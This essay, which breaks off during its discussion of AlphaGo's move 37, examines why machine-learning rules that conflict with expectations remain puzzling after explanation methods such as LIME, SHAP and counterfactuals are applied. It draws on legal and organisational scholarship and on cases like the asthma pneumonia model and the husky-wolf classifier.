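# Why counter-intuitive machine-learning models stay hard for organisations to understand after they have been explained

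## Black boxes, explanation methods and the people who use them in organisations

Companies, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models to predict individual outcomes, such as whether a customer will cancel, whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a borrower will repay. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods for describing what the models do. But people can know exactly which information drives a prediction and still find that the rule makes no sense to them. This problem gets much less attention, and it is not clear that explaining the model solves it.

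On 9 June 2017 a data science team at a US e-commerce company showed two business analysts its work on predicting which customers would cancel a paid service. The team presented a feature importance list, which ranks features (measurable attributes of a customer, such as whether email is switched on) by how much the model relies on them. Much of the list looked familiar, but one analyst asked why a feature that his business considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager suggested that the business might already be acting on that feature, so its importance had gone down over time. This may have been right, but nobody could confirm or refute it from the list. Passi and Jackson recorded the exchange during six months of fieldwork at the company (*Trust in Data Science*, 2018).

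Everyone at that meeting could see which features the model used, but not why those features should matter more than the one the analyst had in mind. Why can people still not understand this after the model has been explained, and what can an organisation do about it?

### What a trained model is, and why people call it a black box

A machine-learning algorithm is a procedure for finding patterns in examples, and a model is the result of running it on a particular dataset. A bank, for example, collects records of past borrowers, each with some features (income, debts, time at current address) and a known outcome (repaid or defaulted). The algorithm compares the model's predictions with those outcomes and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the errors are small, without anyone writing a rule about debt. The finished model is a function that takes the features a clerk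 enters for a new applicant and returns a number, such as the risk of default.

Developers choose the type of model and the data, but training sets the parameters. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that these parameters interact in nonlinear ways, so even someone who can see every value may be unable to work out how the model turns a given input into a given output. Such models are therefore called "black boxes", although nothing physically stops anyone from looking inside.

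People fail to understand models for other reasons too. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity, which is the inability to see or follow how a model reaches its outputs. The first is concealment, where the owner keeps the model secret, usually citing trade secrets or the risk that people will game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that owners can use both reasons to hide biased or careless design. The second is a lack of technical skill. If a bank published its source code, most of its customers and managers would learn nothing from it. The third is a mismatch between high-dimensional optimisation and human reasoning. Training can weigh hundreds of variables against one another at once, more than a person can hold in mind.

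In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) extended this taxonomy with a difficulty that can remain after all three others are resolved. Even when people can read a model's rules, the model may rely on a relationship that nobody can make sense of.

### Five ways to explain one refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a bank turns down an applicant who earns 3,200 dollars a month, owes 9,000 dollars, and has lived at her address for 14 months.

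Suppose first that the bank uses an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read its rules directly, such as a scorecard. The applicant gets 45 points for income, 20 for debts and 30 for residence, which makes 95, and the bank requires 100. Anyone can check this by hand. The example is invented except for the residence points, which come from a credit-scoring system that Winnie Taylor described in a law review in 1980 and that Selbst and Barocas quote. Applicants who had been at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Between six months and a year and five months they got 30, and from a year and a half to three years and five months they got 27. They did not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. The rule is easy to read but baffling, since the applicant would have passed, with 104 points, if she had moved house last week.

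A bank might choose a model that is harder to read because it expects more accurate predictions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built its explainable-AI programme on the premise that the most accurate models are often the least explainable. Hafermalz and Huysman (2021), in *Please Explain*, note that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has called this trade-off a myth, but plenty of organisations act as if it were true. Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a black box, which puts the applicant's risk of default at 24%. The average applicant scores 12%, and the bank refuses anyone above 20%. Every explanation from here on is post hoc, which means that a separate method produces it after training.

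A feature importance list for this model might give debts 45%, residence 30% and income 25%. Some algorithms produce such a list as a by-product. Another common way is to shuffle one feature at a time among all the applicants and measure how much worse the predictions become. The list describes the model's behaviour across all applicants, so it contains nothing specific to this one. A plain list also doesn't show direction, so a reader can see that residence matters but not whether a long stay helps or hurts.

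LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, explains one case at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, for example with a little more debt or a few months less at her address, and runs each one through the black box. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies that resemble her most. In the formula for people similar to her, each extra 1,000 dollars of debt might add 1.7 percentage points of risk and each extra month at the address 0.8. Zednik warns that such approximations hold only for a limited range of inputs and may misrepresent the model. In this example, extending the residence line would push the applicant's risk past 100% before she had lived there ten years.

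SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, starts from the difference between this applicant's 24% and the average of 12%, and divides it among the features. The division follows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a team:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

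$N$ is the set of features, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have this applicant's values and the method fills in the rest from other applicants. The fraction makes the sum an average over every possible order of revealing her features. Suppose revealing her 14 months of residence raises the predicted risk by 2 points when her debts are still hidden and by 8 points when they are already known. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so residence receives 5 points. If the same averaging gives debts 8 points and income −1, these contributions and the average prediction of 12 add up to her predicted risk: 12 + 5 + 8 − 1 = 24.

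A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. If the applicant's debts had been below 6,000 dollars, her risk would have been 19%, and the bank would have lent to her. It would also have lent, at a risk of 15%, if she had moved in less than six months ago. Both explanations are correct, so somebody has to choose which to pass on. A sensible lender would send the one about debt, because the applicant can do something about it, and the strange one would stay in the bank's files.

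How far the bank can trust any of these explanations depends on their faithfulness, meaning how accurately they describe what the model does. Researchers distinguish this from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. Hafermalz and Huysman describe one technical strategy in which an interface gives people a satisfying rationalisation that may have little or no connection to the model's workings. Even a perfectly faithful explanation, however, would leave the bank with the same odd residence rule.

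### Three questions that sound alike

A person who asks the bank to explain the refusal could be asking how this kind of algorithm works. A data scientist can answer in general terms, perhaps by describing how the program combines hundreds of small decision trees, and the answer is the same for every applicant. Passi and Jackson found that business teams sometimes had little use for such general explanations.

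A user may be asking why the model gave this output. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals help answer that question, and a scorecard shows the answer without them. A feature importance list gives at most a rough hint, since it covers the whole model rather than this one output.

Or she could be asking why the rule holds in the world, that is, why people who have stayed for a year default more often than people who arrived last month. Perhaps newcomers have recently passed a landlord's credit check. Perhaps the bank used to approve newcomers only when everything else about them looked excellent, so the newcomers in its records are unusually safe. Or perhaps the software entered zero whenever a clerk left the field blank, and clerks mostly left it blank for old, reliable customers. In the first case the bank might reasonably keep the rule. In the second the rule would fail as soon as the bank lent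 to ordinary newcomers, and in the third the rule has nothing to do with moving house. SHAP would assign residence the same 5 points in all three cases, because the model is the same.

American credit law requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. The sample form in the federal regulation offers 24 of them, including "length of residence". But according to the official commentary, as Selbst and Barocas quoted it in 2018, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An applicant might therefore receive a truthful letter that cites her length of residence, and she would probably take it as advice to stay at her address, even though under the old scorecard staying until the eighteenth month would lower her score by another three points.

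Zednik reserves the word "why" for this kind of question, about a regularity in the environment and whether the model tracks it, and is more hopeful about the methods. One of Zednik's examples is an old and probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather, because the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine. A heatmap, which shows the parts of an image most responsible for a classification, would have highlighted the clouds. This works because the viewer can recognise a cloud and already knows that clouds have nothing to do with which side a tank belongs to. Zednik concedes that heatmaps help less when a model picks up patterns that people cannot recognise or label, and suggests that LIME might help in those cases. That seems too generous. LIME would give a simpler description of the model, but the bank already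 has a simple description of its residence rule and needs information about borrowers.

The methods do help with the first step. Nobody would think of investigating the residence field without knowing that it mattered.

### Who asks, and what for

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, consider why a certain car is red. One answer is that it reflects light at wavelengths between roughly 625 and 740 nanometres. Another is that someone painted it red, and a third is that the dealer had no other colour when the owner bought it. All three can be true, but which of them explains anything depends on what the asker already knows and what she wants to do with the answer, and people in an organisation differ in both.

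Data scientists build the model and have to repair it. They want to know things like whether it is calibrated (whether about 20% of the people given a 20% risk of default do default) and whether someone could fool it with doctored inputs. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists such questions and observes that the field still concentrates on data scientists. Consistent with this, *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommenders, summarises earlier research which found that engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging and model development.

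Domain experts, such as loan officers, radiologists, recruiters and business analysts, know the field in which the model is used. Hafermalz and Huysman suggest that a recruiter who learns why the model ranked one candidate above the others might revise her own idea of a good candidate. They also ask what a radiologist stands to gain from an explanation if the system may replace her. *XABPs* (2025), a paper on automated business processes, matches explanations to recipients. It includes causal analysis among those for business analysts and domain experts, and lists dashboards and alerts for process managers. That seems right, because domain experts have the background to notice that a residence rule is peculiar and are the most likely to ask why it should hold.

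Project managers carry questions and answers between these two groups but often cannot settle the questions, as happened with the manager at the June 2017 meeting. Executives decide whether to pay for a model and use it to guide the organisation's work. Passi and Jackson interviewed one executive who wanted to understand the main factors and the process behind a result, and cared less about the exact algorithm.

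These purposes get mixed up in practice. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, includes a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project of theirs. Twenty wanted their explanations to help people understand patterns in the data, 20 wanted to enhance trust and 18 wanted to debug a model; some named several goals. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations. The sample is small, and the projects may not have met these aims. Still, the aims require different things. An engineer hunting a bug needs an account of the model, which the methods supply. Someone who wants to understand a pattern in the data has to find out what is going on among the borrowers, and a SHAP value is at most a hint about where to look.

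## The argument that a transparent model can still make no sense

Selbst and Barocas wrote for lawyers and policymakers who wanted algorithms to come with explanations, so that courts and regulators could judge whether the decisions were justified. They argue that explaining the model will often not be enough for this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some models are so complicated that nobody can follow their rules.
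2. Researchers can often fix this, either by building a simpler model or by describing the complicated one.
3. Even then, the rules may rest on relationships that nobody can make sense of.
4. People usually judge a rule by intuition, which means that they read it and see whether it fits what they already know.
5. Intuition gives no verdict on a relationship that makes no sense to anyone, and much of the value of machine learning lies in finding such relationships.
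6. So anyone who wants to judge these rules needs something besides a description of the model, such as a record of how its developers built it.

Most explainable-AI research concerns the first two steps. The rest are less familiar and easier to dispute.

### Models that are too complicated to follow

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot follow them in practice, even with full access and the right training. Four mathematical properties of a model affect how hard it is to follow.

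A model is linear if its output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. In symbols,

$$f(x)=a+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots+b_nx_n$$

where each $b_i$ gives the effect of one feature, whatever values the others have. If every extra 1,000 dollars of debt adds 1.7 percentage points of risk, anyone can work out what 5,000 dollars will add. A model is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature only ever pushes the output in one direction. Debt might hurt a lot at first and only a little later, which is not linear, but a reader still knows that more debt never helps. A model is continuous if a small change in an input never makes the output jump. Dimensionality is the number of variables. People can plot two or three variables on a graph, and beyond that they have to keep the interactions in their heads. Ten features already form 45 pairs that might interact, and a hundred form 4,950.

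Selbst and Barocas cite the old scorecard as a system that is complex in all four ways. As an applicant's time at her address increases, her residence points fall and later rise, in jumps, and residence is only one of several features.

But a clerk with the table in front of her could score any applicant in a minute or two. The four properties rest on a test that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls simulatability, which is whether a person can run the model in her mind and get the correct outputs. She may be able to do this for every combination of inputs, or only for a few inputs whose effects she knows. The four properties affect how hard simulation is, but they don't determine whether someone can do it. The scorecard passes the test, at least when the person has the table in front of her. A linear formula with 5,000 features would fail, although it is also monotonic and continuous.

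Selbst and Barocas admit that this notion of understanding is "remarkably flat" and treat it as a minimum. The clerk can give every applicant the right number of points without having any idea why 14 months is worse than one month. Simulatability also leaves out part of what makes image-recognition models hard to follow, which is that they can build their own features that people have no words for. Selbst and Barocas set that problem aside because models for decisions such as credit mostly use features that experts chose, such as length of employment.

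### Rules that are simple and still make no sense

Selbst and Barocas call a relationship nonintuitive when people can see it plainly but cannot think of a sensible explanation for it. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers using the fruit people eat for breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them. If the whole model were a single rule, that people who eat melon should see advertisements for boots, it would be easy to apply, but nobody could say why it worked.

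People who complain about such a rule often ask for more transparency, even though they can already see the whole rule. They want something closer to what social scientists call face validity, the sense that a measure is credible because it fits what people already know about the subject.

A footnote in the article explains the choice of word by distinguishing three kinds of result. An "unintuitive" result is one that people would not expect but easily understand once someone explains it. For example, a bank might be puzzled to find that customers with small loans default more often, until someone points out that it lets its riskiest customers borrow only small sums. A "counterintuitive" result is the opposite of what people expect, as it would be if high earners defaulted more often than low earners. A "nonintuitive" result is one that people cannot reason about intuitively at all, as it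 might be if borrowers who paid their phone bill on a Tuesday defaulted less.

These distinctions are clear but hard to apply in a meeting. In June 2017, the analyst could not explain why a feature he expected was missing from the top ten, and the project manager offered him an explanation on the spot. Nobody there could have said which of the three words applied, because that depended on whether the manager's explanation was true. From here on, "counter-intuitive" therefore describes any result or rule that conflicts with what people in the field expect, and "nonintuitive" keeps its narrower meaning.

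A model can be inscrutable, counter-intuitive, both or neither:

| | People can follow the model | Nobody can follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| It fits what people expect | A scorecard that deducts points for missed payments | A large neural network that labels photographs of cats as cats |
| It conflicts with what people expect | The old scorecard, on which applicants lose points by staying at their address | The bank's black box, which would have lent to the applicant if she had just moved in |

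According to Selbst and Barocas, there can be nothing intuitive about a model that resists all interrogation. This is true of the cat network's rules, which nobody knows, but its results are what anyone would expect, and that is usually enough to stop people asking questions. Hafermalz and Huysman observe that a driver told by Google Maps to turn right in 200 metres does not wonder why, because the application has got her to her destination before.

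Explanation methods help people move from the right-hand column of the table towards the left. They do not make a strange rule sensible, and they can make a model that seemed sensible look strange. A hospital might be content with a black box whose predictions look reasonable until an explanation shows that the model relies on something no doctor would have considered.

### How people get from a rule to a judgement

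Some of the reasons people want explanations have little to do with whether the rules are any good. Selbst and Barocas mention dignity, since people may feel that a decision about them should come with reasons, and they note that people may want to get a better decision next time. People may also want an explanation so they can judge the rules, and the legal scholar Pauline Kim argued that an interpretable model at least lets them discuss whether its use is justified. Selbst and Barocas ask what would happen in such a discussion.

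"The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines" argues that when someone states a rule, other people use what they already know to work out why it holds and whether it is acceptable. The paper calls intuition the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a rule and evaluating it. People make this step so quickly that they hardly notice it. Someone who reads that a bank deducts points for missed payments, for example, has probably agreed with the rule before anyone gives a reason for it.

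Intuition also helps people judge a rule that is plainly wrong, as when researchers found that a pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Selbst and Barocas then imagine that the model had relied on skin cancer instead. The explanation would be just as clear, but doctors could not see what skin cancer had to do with pneumonia. Nor could they simply dismiss the relationship as an artefact (a pattern in the data that does not hold for the model's intended purpose), so they would not know whether to trust the rule.

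The example may be weaker than it looks, because a doctor could probably think of reasons for a link between skin cancer and death from pneumonia within a few minutes. Skin cancer is more common among old people and people who take drugs that suppress the immune system, and both groups might be more likely to die of pneumonia. But patients under treatment for skin cancer also see doctors often, so someone might catch their pneumonia early. The doctor could therefore explain the model's result whether it counted skin cancer for or against a patient. However, such explanations are easy to invent, and nobody has checked these.

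Selbst and Barocas give an example of this from their own experience. The inventors of LIME used it to examine a model that distinguished wolves from huskies, and found that the model relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. This makes sense, because wolves live in snowy places. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, and had to look it up. The explanation would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

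They still see value in intuition. A model has only its training data, while a person has a lifetime of other experience and can think of rival explanations for the same pattern and argue about them. This helps a lot with rules that are clearly sensible or clearly mistaken, but an organisation still has to decide what to do about the others.

Computer scientists who inspect models tend to remove only the relationships that look wrong, whereas some legal scholars would keep only those that look right. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model selects applicants by their musical taste, which correlates both with job performance and with membership of a legally protected group. If the employer cannot explain why musical taste should predict performance, Grimmelmann and Westreich would have a court presume that the model is really selecting by group membership. Selbst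 and Barocas object that musical taste might reflect some unknown third trait that makes people better at the job. That is possible, but the employer could rebut the presumption by finding the trait. Until someone finds it, either the employer or the applicants must bear the consequences of not knowing, and it seems fairer that the employer should.

American bank regulators also tend to favour models that make intuitive sense. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance called for experts to "check the intuition behind the outcomes and confirm that the results make sense". A later bulletin recommended that individual features have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. A bank that follows this advice will rarely have to defend a rule like the one about residence, but it will also discard any true pattern that its experts cannot explain.

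### Why a causal model could be just as strange

Selbst and Barocas think that people object to correlations that do not fit a familiar causal story, even though that story may itself be false. Hardly anyone objects to a correlation between missed payments and default, for example. Critics often blame strange rules on machine learning's reliance on mere correlations and ask for models based on causes, but Selbst and Barocas think that this misdescribes the complaint.

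Real causes can also be unfamiliar. A person's behaviour on a given day may depend on mood, sleep, food and much else, and careful experiments can reveal causes as surprising as any pattern in a bank's old records. Suppose a bank could randomly assign people to move house, and found that moving made them more likely to repay. The bank would have established a cause, but its loan officers would be as puzzled as if they had only seen the pattern in the records.

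Selbst and Barocas go further and say that the only advantage of causal models in such cases would be more reliable predictions. This seems too dismissive. If newcomers look safe only because of an old lending policy, a causal account would include that policy, and the bank would know that the rule depends on it. The rule would still not be intuitive in Selbst and Barocas's sense, but many lenders would gladly give up intuitiveness to know when a rule will stop working.

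### What people in organisations do with a puzzling rule

A model is "nonintuitive", by definition, when people cannot find a story that explains it. Yet Selbst and Barocas also remark that people cannot resist speculating about things they do not understand, and organisational theory suggests that they seldom go long without a story.

The organisational theorist Karl Weick used the word "sensemaking" for the way people fit events into frameworks they already have, particularly when something surprises them. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies his account to explanations of machine-learning models. Weick lists seven properties of sensemaking, and three bear directly on counter-intuitive rules. One is identity, because when several explanations are available, people adopt the one that lets them keep a good opinion of themselves. Another is social setting, because people's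 conclusions depend on who trained them and who they think will check their work. The third is a preference for plausibility over accuracy. People want to know enough to get on with their jobs, and once they have a plausible explanation they tend not to look for the correct one.

The remaining properties concern how understanding develops over time. People make sense of things by looking back, so Kaur and colleagues suggest that an explanation may do harm if people see it before they have thought about the prediction themselves. They also expect what people take from explanations to depend on the order they appear in, which parts stand out, and any interruptions.

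A loan officer who has spent twenty years turning away people with no settled address will dislike the residence rule, because it implies that she has been refusing good customers. If she hears that the software records a blank field as zero months, she can attribute the rule to a data error and protect her reputation. The data scientist who built the model would rather believe that the rule reflects something true about people who move. Either of them could be right, but since each already has an explanation, neither has much reason to check the forms.

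This argument applies a theory, and it needs evidence. Kaur and colleagues present their points as proposed claims and illustrate them with short scenarios, which they say do not show that a given property caused what happened. Their criticism of existing methods is better supported, since it concerns what these methods leave out. For example, a bar chart of the symptoms behind a diagnosis leaves out the relevant symptoms that nurses have noticed in the patient's visiting family.

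Hafermalz and Huysman reach a similar point by asking who uses an explanation, for what purpose, and where it resides. It might reside in a set of rules fixed in advance, a record of what happened, or a reconstruction that someone produces afterwards. They compare DARPA's explainable-AI programme, which was largely about making models easier to interpret, with the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines. Under the guidelines, organisations should also explain how far the system shapes their decisions and why they use it at all, in terms suited to anyone from a layperson to a researcher. This is extremely ambitious, as Hafermalz and Huysman point out, but such a broad account is more likely to include the reason for a puzzling rule. The reason for the bank's residence rule, for example, might lie in an old lending policy or in the habits of clerks, and an explanation that resides only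 in the model will contain neither.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe explanation as a socio-technical design problem, meaning that its quality depends on the recipient, her goals and the circumstances as well as on the algorithm. They define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, her working picture of how something behaves. The faults they list include incoherence, such as when an explanation conflicts with that picture without making clear why.

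This definition is hard to satisfy when a rule is counter-intuitive. A truthful account of the residence rule conflicts with most loan officers' mental models. The bank could improve the fit by leaving residence out, but Martens and colleagues also count unfaithful explanations as bad. Until somebody finds out why the rule holds, the bank cannot give an explanation that is both faithful and consistent with those mental models. Martens and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy" and remark that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble with the difference.

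### Whether inscrutability is the builders' choice

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Kroll (2018) disputes the first step of the argument. Kroll holds that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people designed it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough to use. Others can understand it through its goals and design, or by measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. If outsiders can do neither, the people who control the system have kept them out or have not bothered to make it possible. Kroll does not accept complexity as an excuse, since aviation systems are also complex and still come with robust guarantees of safety. Kroll would call it malpractice for a company to deploy inadequate technology and then describe the results as inscrutable.

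Much of this is convincing. A bank that chose a black box when it could have used a scorecard should not be able to use the excuse that nobody can understand the model. But the third step still holds, because the old scorecard was not a black box. A person could know who designed it, for what purpose and how well it predicted, and still not know why borrowers at 14 months should be worse risks than borrowers at one.

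Kroll comes nearest to this problem with an example about clothes. A credit model might well learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and are therefore more likely to repay. He argues that a careful review should reject such a model, because nice clothes do not create creditworthiness and applicants could dress up to fool it. That sounds right, but the case is easy because everyone understands how clothes relate to income. Reviewers can use that understanding to see the flaw, which is the use of intuition that Selbst and Barocas describe. They would have no similar understanding to draw on if the feature were skin cancer in a pneumonia model.

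Kroll's best answer would be that organisations should test the rule. Experiments and regular measurement can show whether it keeps working even if nobody understands it, and design records might show that a blank field counts as zero. Both sides want developers to document their choices, so they disagree less than the title of his paper suggests.

### Whether human decisions are any clearer

Another objection is that people demand fuller explanations from machines than from one another. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that human decisions often rest on hunches and first impressions, and that people invent reasons afterwards without realising it. A well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than a dishevelled one, whatever reasons the checker records. Yet a House of Lords committee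 concluded in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions.

Zerilli and colleagues would accept the kind of explanation that people normally give, in terms of what someone believed and wanted. For example, we can understand that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she had spent too much the week before and is saving for a house, without scanning her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of describing behaviour the intentional stance, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should aim for roughly the same level. If doctors may act on hunches they cannot explain, it is not obvious why a model should have to give a sensible explanation for its judgements about skin cancer.

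Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be just as opaque as machines but replies that they are opaque in a familiar way. Human minds developed slowly and resemble one another, whereas AI systems change quickly and vary with their data and goals. A bank has a fair idea of what might really be influencing a loan officer, such as prejudice, tiredness or a preference for well-dressed applicants, and can take precautions. It has no such list for a new model. Hill calls people's hidden reasoning "safe", which is generous, and offers no data on how uniform it is. For counter-intuitive rules, though, the reply seems basically right, because a model can find relationships that no employee would have thought of, and organisations buy models partly for that reason.

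Zerilli, one of the critics, offers what may be a better reply in a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. He argues that a brief explanation is often enough for judging a decision if it describes the system in terms of something like beliefs and goals and lets people predict what the system will do. The explanation doesn't have to match the system's inner workings. If a tool treated someone's Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing as signs of criminality, knowing this would be enough for a legal challenge. But Zerilli adds that such explanations are enough only for someone who already has the relevant knowledge, such as the norms of chess, sentencing or prudent lending.

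The skin-cancer case doesn't meet that condition. A doctor who learns that the model treats skin cancer as affecting the risk from pneumonia can predict what it will do with her next patient, but she can't tell from her training whether it is right. The complaint about double standards still applies to anyone who would ban every strange rule while letting doctors follow their hunches, but it doesn't help her decide whether to follow this particular rule.

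### Whether Burrell had already described the problem

The distinction may also not have been new. Burrell's third source of opacity, the mismatch between optimisation and human reasoning, included features and operations that have no ready meaning for people, as well as the number of variables. A rule about skin cancer could be another instance of this mismatch, in which case it would not need a separate category.

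Selbst and Barocas say their main aim is to separate two problems that others had conflated. One way to test whether the problems are separate is to see if the same fix removes both. Suppose the hospital replaced its pneumonia model with two yes-or-no questions. Any nurse could apply them, so the mismatch of scale would be gone. But if one question were about skin cancer, the doctors would be just as puzzled as before. On a broad reading, Burrell's category includes both problems, but a simpler model can solve only one of them.

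Jiaming Zeng, Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin built some of the best-known simple models, which predict whether released prisoners will reoffend. People can both read these models and make sense of them. The researchers used only features that each had an intuitive relationship to reoffending. Selbst and Barocas note that a model built from other features might have been simple enough to inspect but still too strange to make intuitive sense.

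## Cases in which a surprising result proved wrong, right or undecided

People sometimes find out whether a strange result was a mistake or a discovery. In the best-known cases, they needed to know how a hospital treated its patients, where some photographs came from or who won a game, and they rarely found the answer by studying the model more closely.

### A pneumonia model that counted asthma as a good sign

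In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. An AUC of 0.86 means that if you pick one patient who died and one who survived, the model gives the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time.

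The project also tried a program that learned readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Anyone with medical training would expect the opposite, but the rule was true of the patients in the records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

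Some invented numbers show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that 20 of every 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home, but only 5 die in intensive care, where doctors send them. Of every 100 patients without asthma, 11 die with ordinary treatment. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict a lower risk of death for asthma patients, and it will be right as long as doctors keep treating them in the same way. If the hospital sends asthma patients home because of these predictions, 15 more of every 100 will die.

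A held-out test, which checks a model on data not used in training, would not have caught this. The patients in the test data had received the same care, so counting asthma as a good sign would have improved a model's score.

The rule was therefore wrong for deciding whom to admit, but it could be right for predicting how patients will do under the usual care, which is what the records show. Health insurers want that prediction, and in a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana described the unrepaired model as a good one for them.

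The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowered the risk, and they knew several ways to remove this pattern. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they could not tell what else needed removing. If pregnant women also received intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was safe. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could see the number responsible and change it.

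Knowledge of how hospitals treat people with asthma settled the matter. The evidence is thinner than the fame of the case suggests, since Caruana and colleagues state the reason without showing an analysis of who received which treatment. Selbst and Barocas add that asthma patients monitor their breathing and so get to hospital earlier. The 2015 paper does not mention this about asthma, although Caruana said something similar in a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody can measure them properly, because the experiment would mean sending asthma patients home to see how many died. A hospital doesn't need to know how much each reason contributed, because if it keeps admitting these patients and the explanation turns out to be wrong, the harm is some wasted beds.

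For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on 9,847 patients from the old project and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so doctors can inspect each part on its own. It found the asthma pattern again. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model would be less reliable, because other features, such as wheezing, can carry the same pattern.

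### A classifier that recognised wolves by the snow

The inventors of LIME deliberately made the husky and wolf classifier rely on snow, but Selbst and Barocas write that they discovered this reliance. The classifier usually appears beside the asthma model as another mistake that an explanation revealed.

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world,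 and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered most to the prediction, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

This is decent evidence that an explanation can help people notice a fault, although no comparison group looked at the same pictures twice without explanations. We can learn little from it about how people respond to a result they can't interpret, because everybody knows that snow isn't part of a wolf.

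The experiment also shows how easily people accept a wrong reason for a pattern. The wolves appeared in snow because three researchers had chosen those photographs. The obvious explanation, that wolves live in snowy places, is wrong here, as Selbst and Barocas allowed it might be. The paper also helps explain why Selbst and Barocas could not agree from memory on which animal had stood in the snow. The training set showed wolves in snow, but the photograph printed in the paper shows a husky in snow, which the classifier took for a wolf.

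The same paper contains a less famous case in which the fault was not planted. Many researchers had trained text classifiers on a standard collection of online discussions, and some published classifiers relied on peculiarities of that collection. One such classifier for religious topics was right on 94% of held-out messages from the collection, compared with 88.6% for a version without many of the suspect words. On a separate set of religious texts, the original was right 57.3% of the time and the cleaned version 69%. Anyone who had relied on the held-out test would have picked the worse classifier, and the problem showed up only on data from another source.

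### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally avoid this because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, called it a very strange move, and his co-commentator Chris Garlock said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply.

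The engineers had some information about why AlphaGo had chosen the move. One of its neural networks, trained on human games, estimated how likely a person was to play each move, and another estimated who was winning. The program combined these estimates with a search through possible continuations. David Silver, who led the project, found that the first network had estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000, but the search had favoured the move anyway. This explains how AlphaGo came to play it, but a Go player would want to know what the stone was good for, and the program's numbers don't show that.

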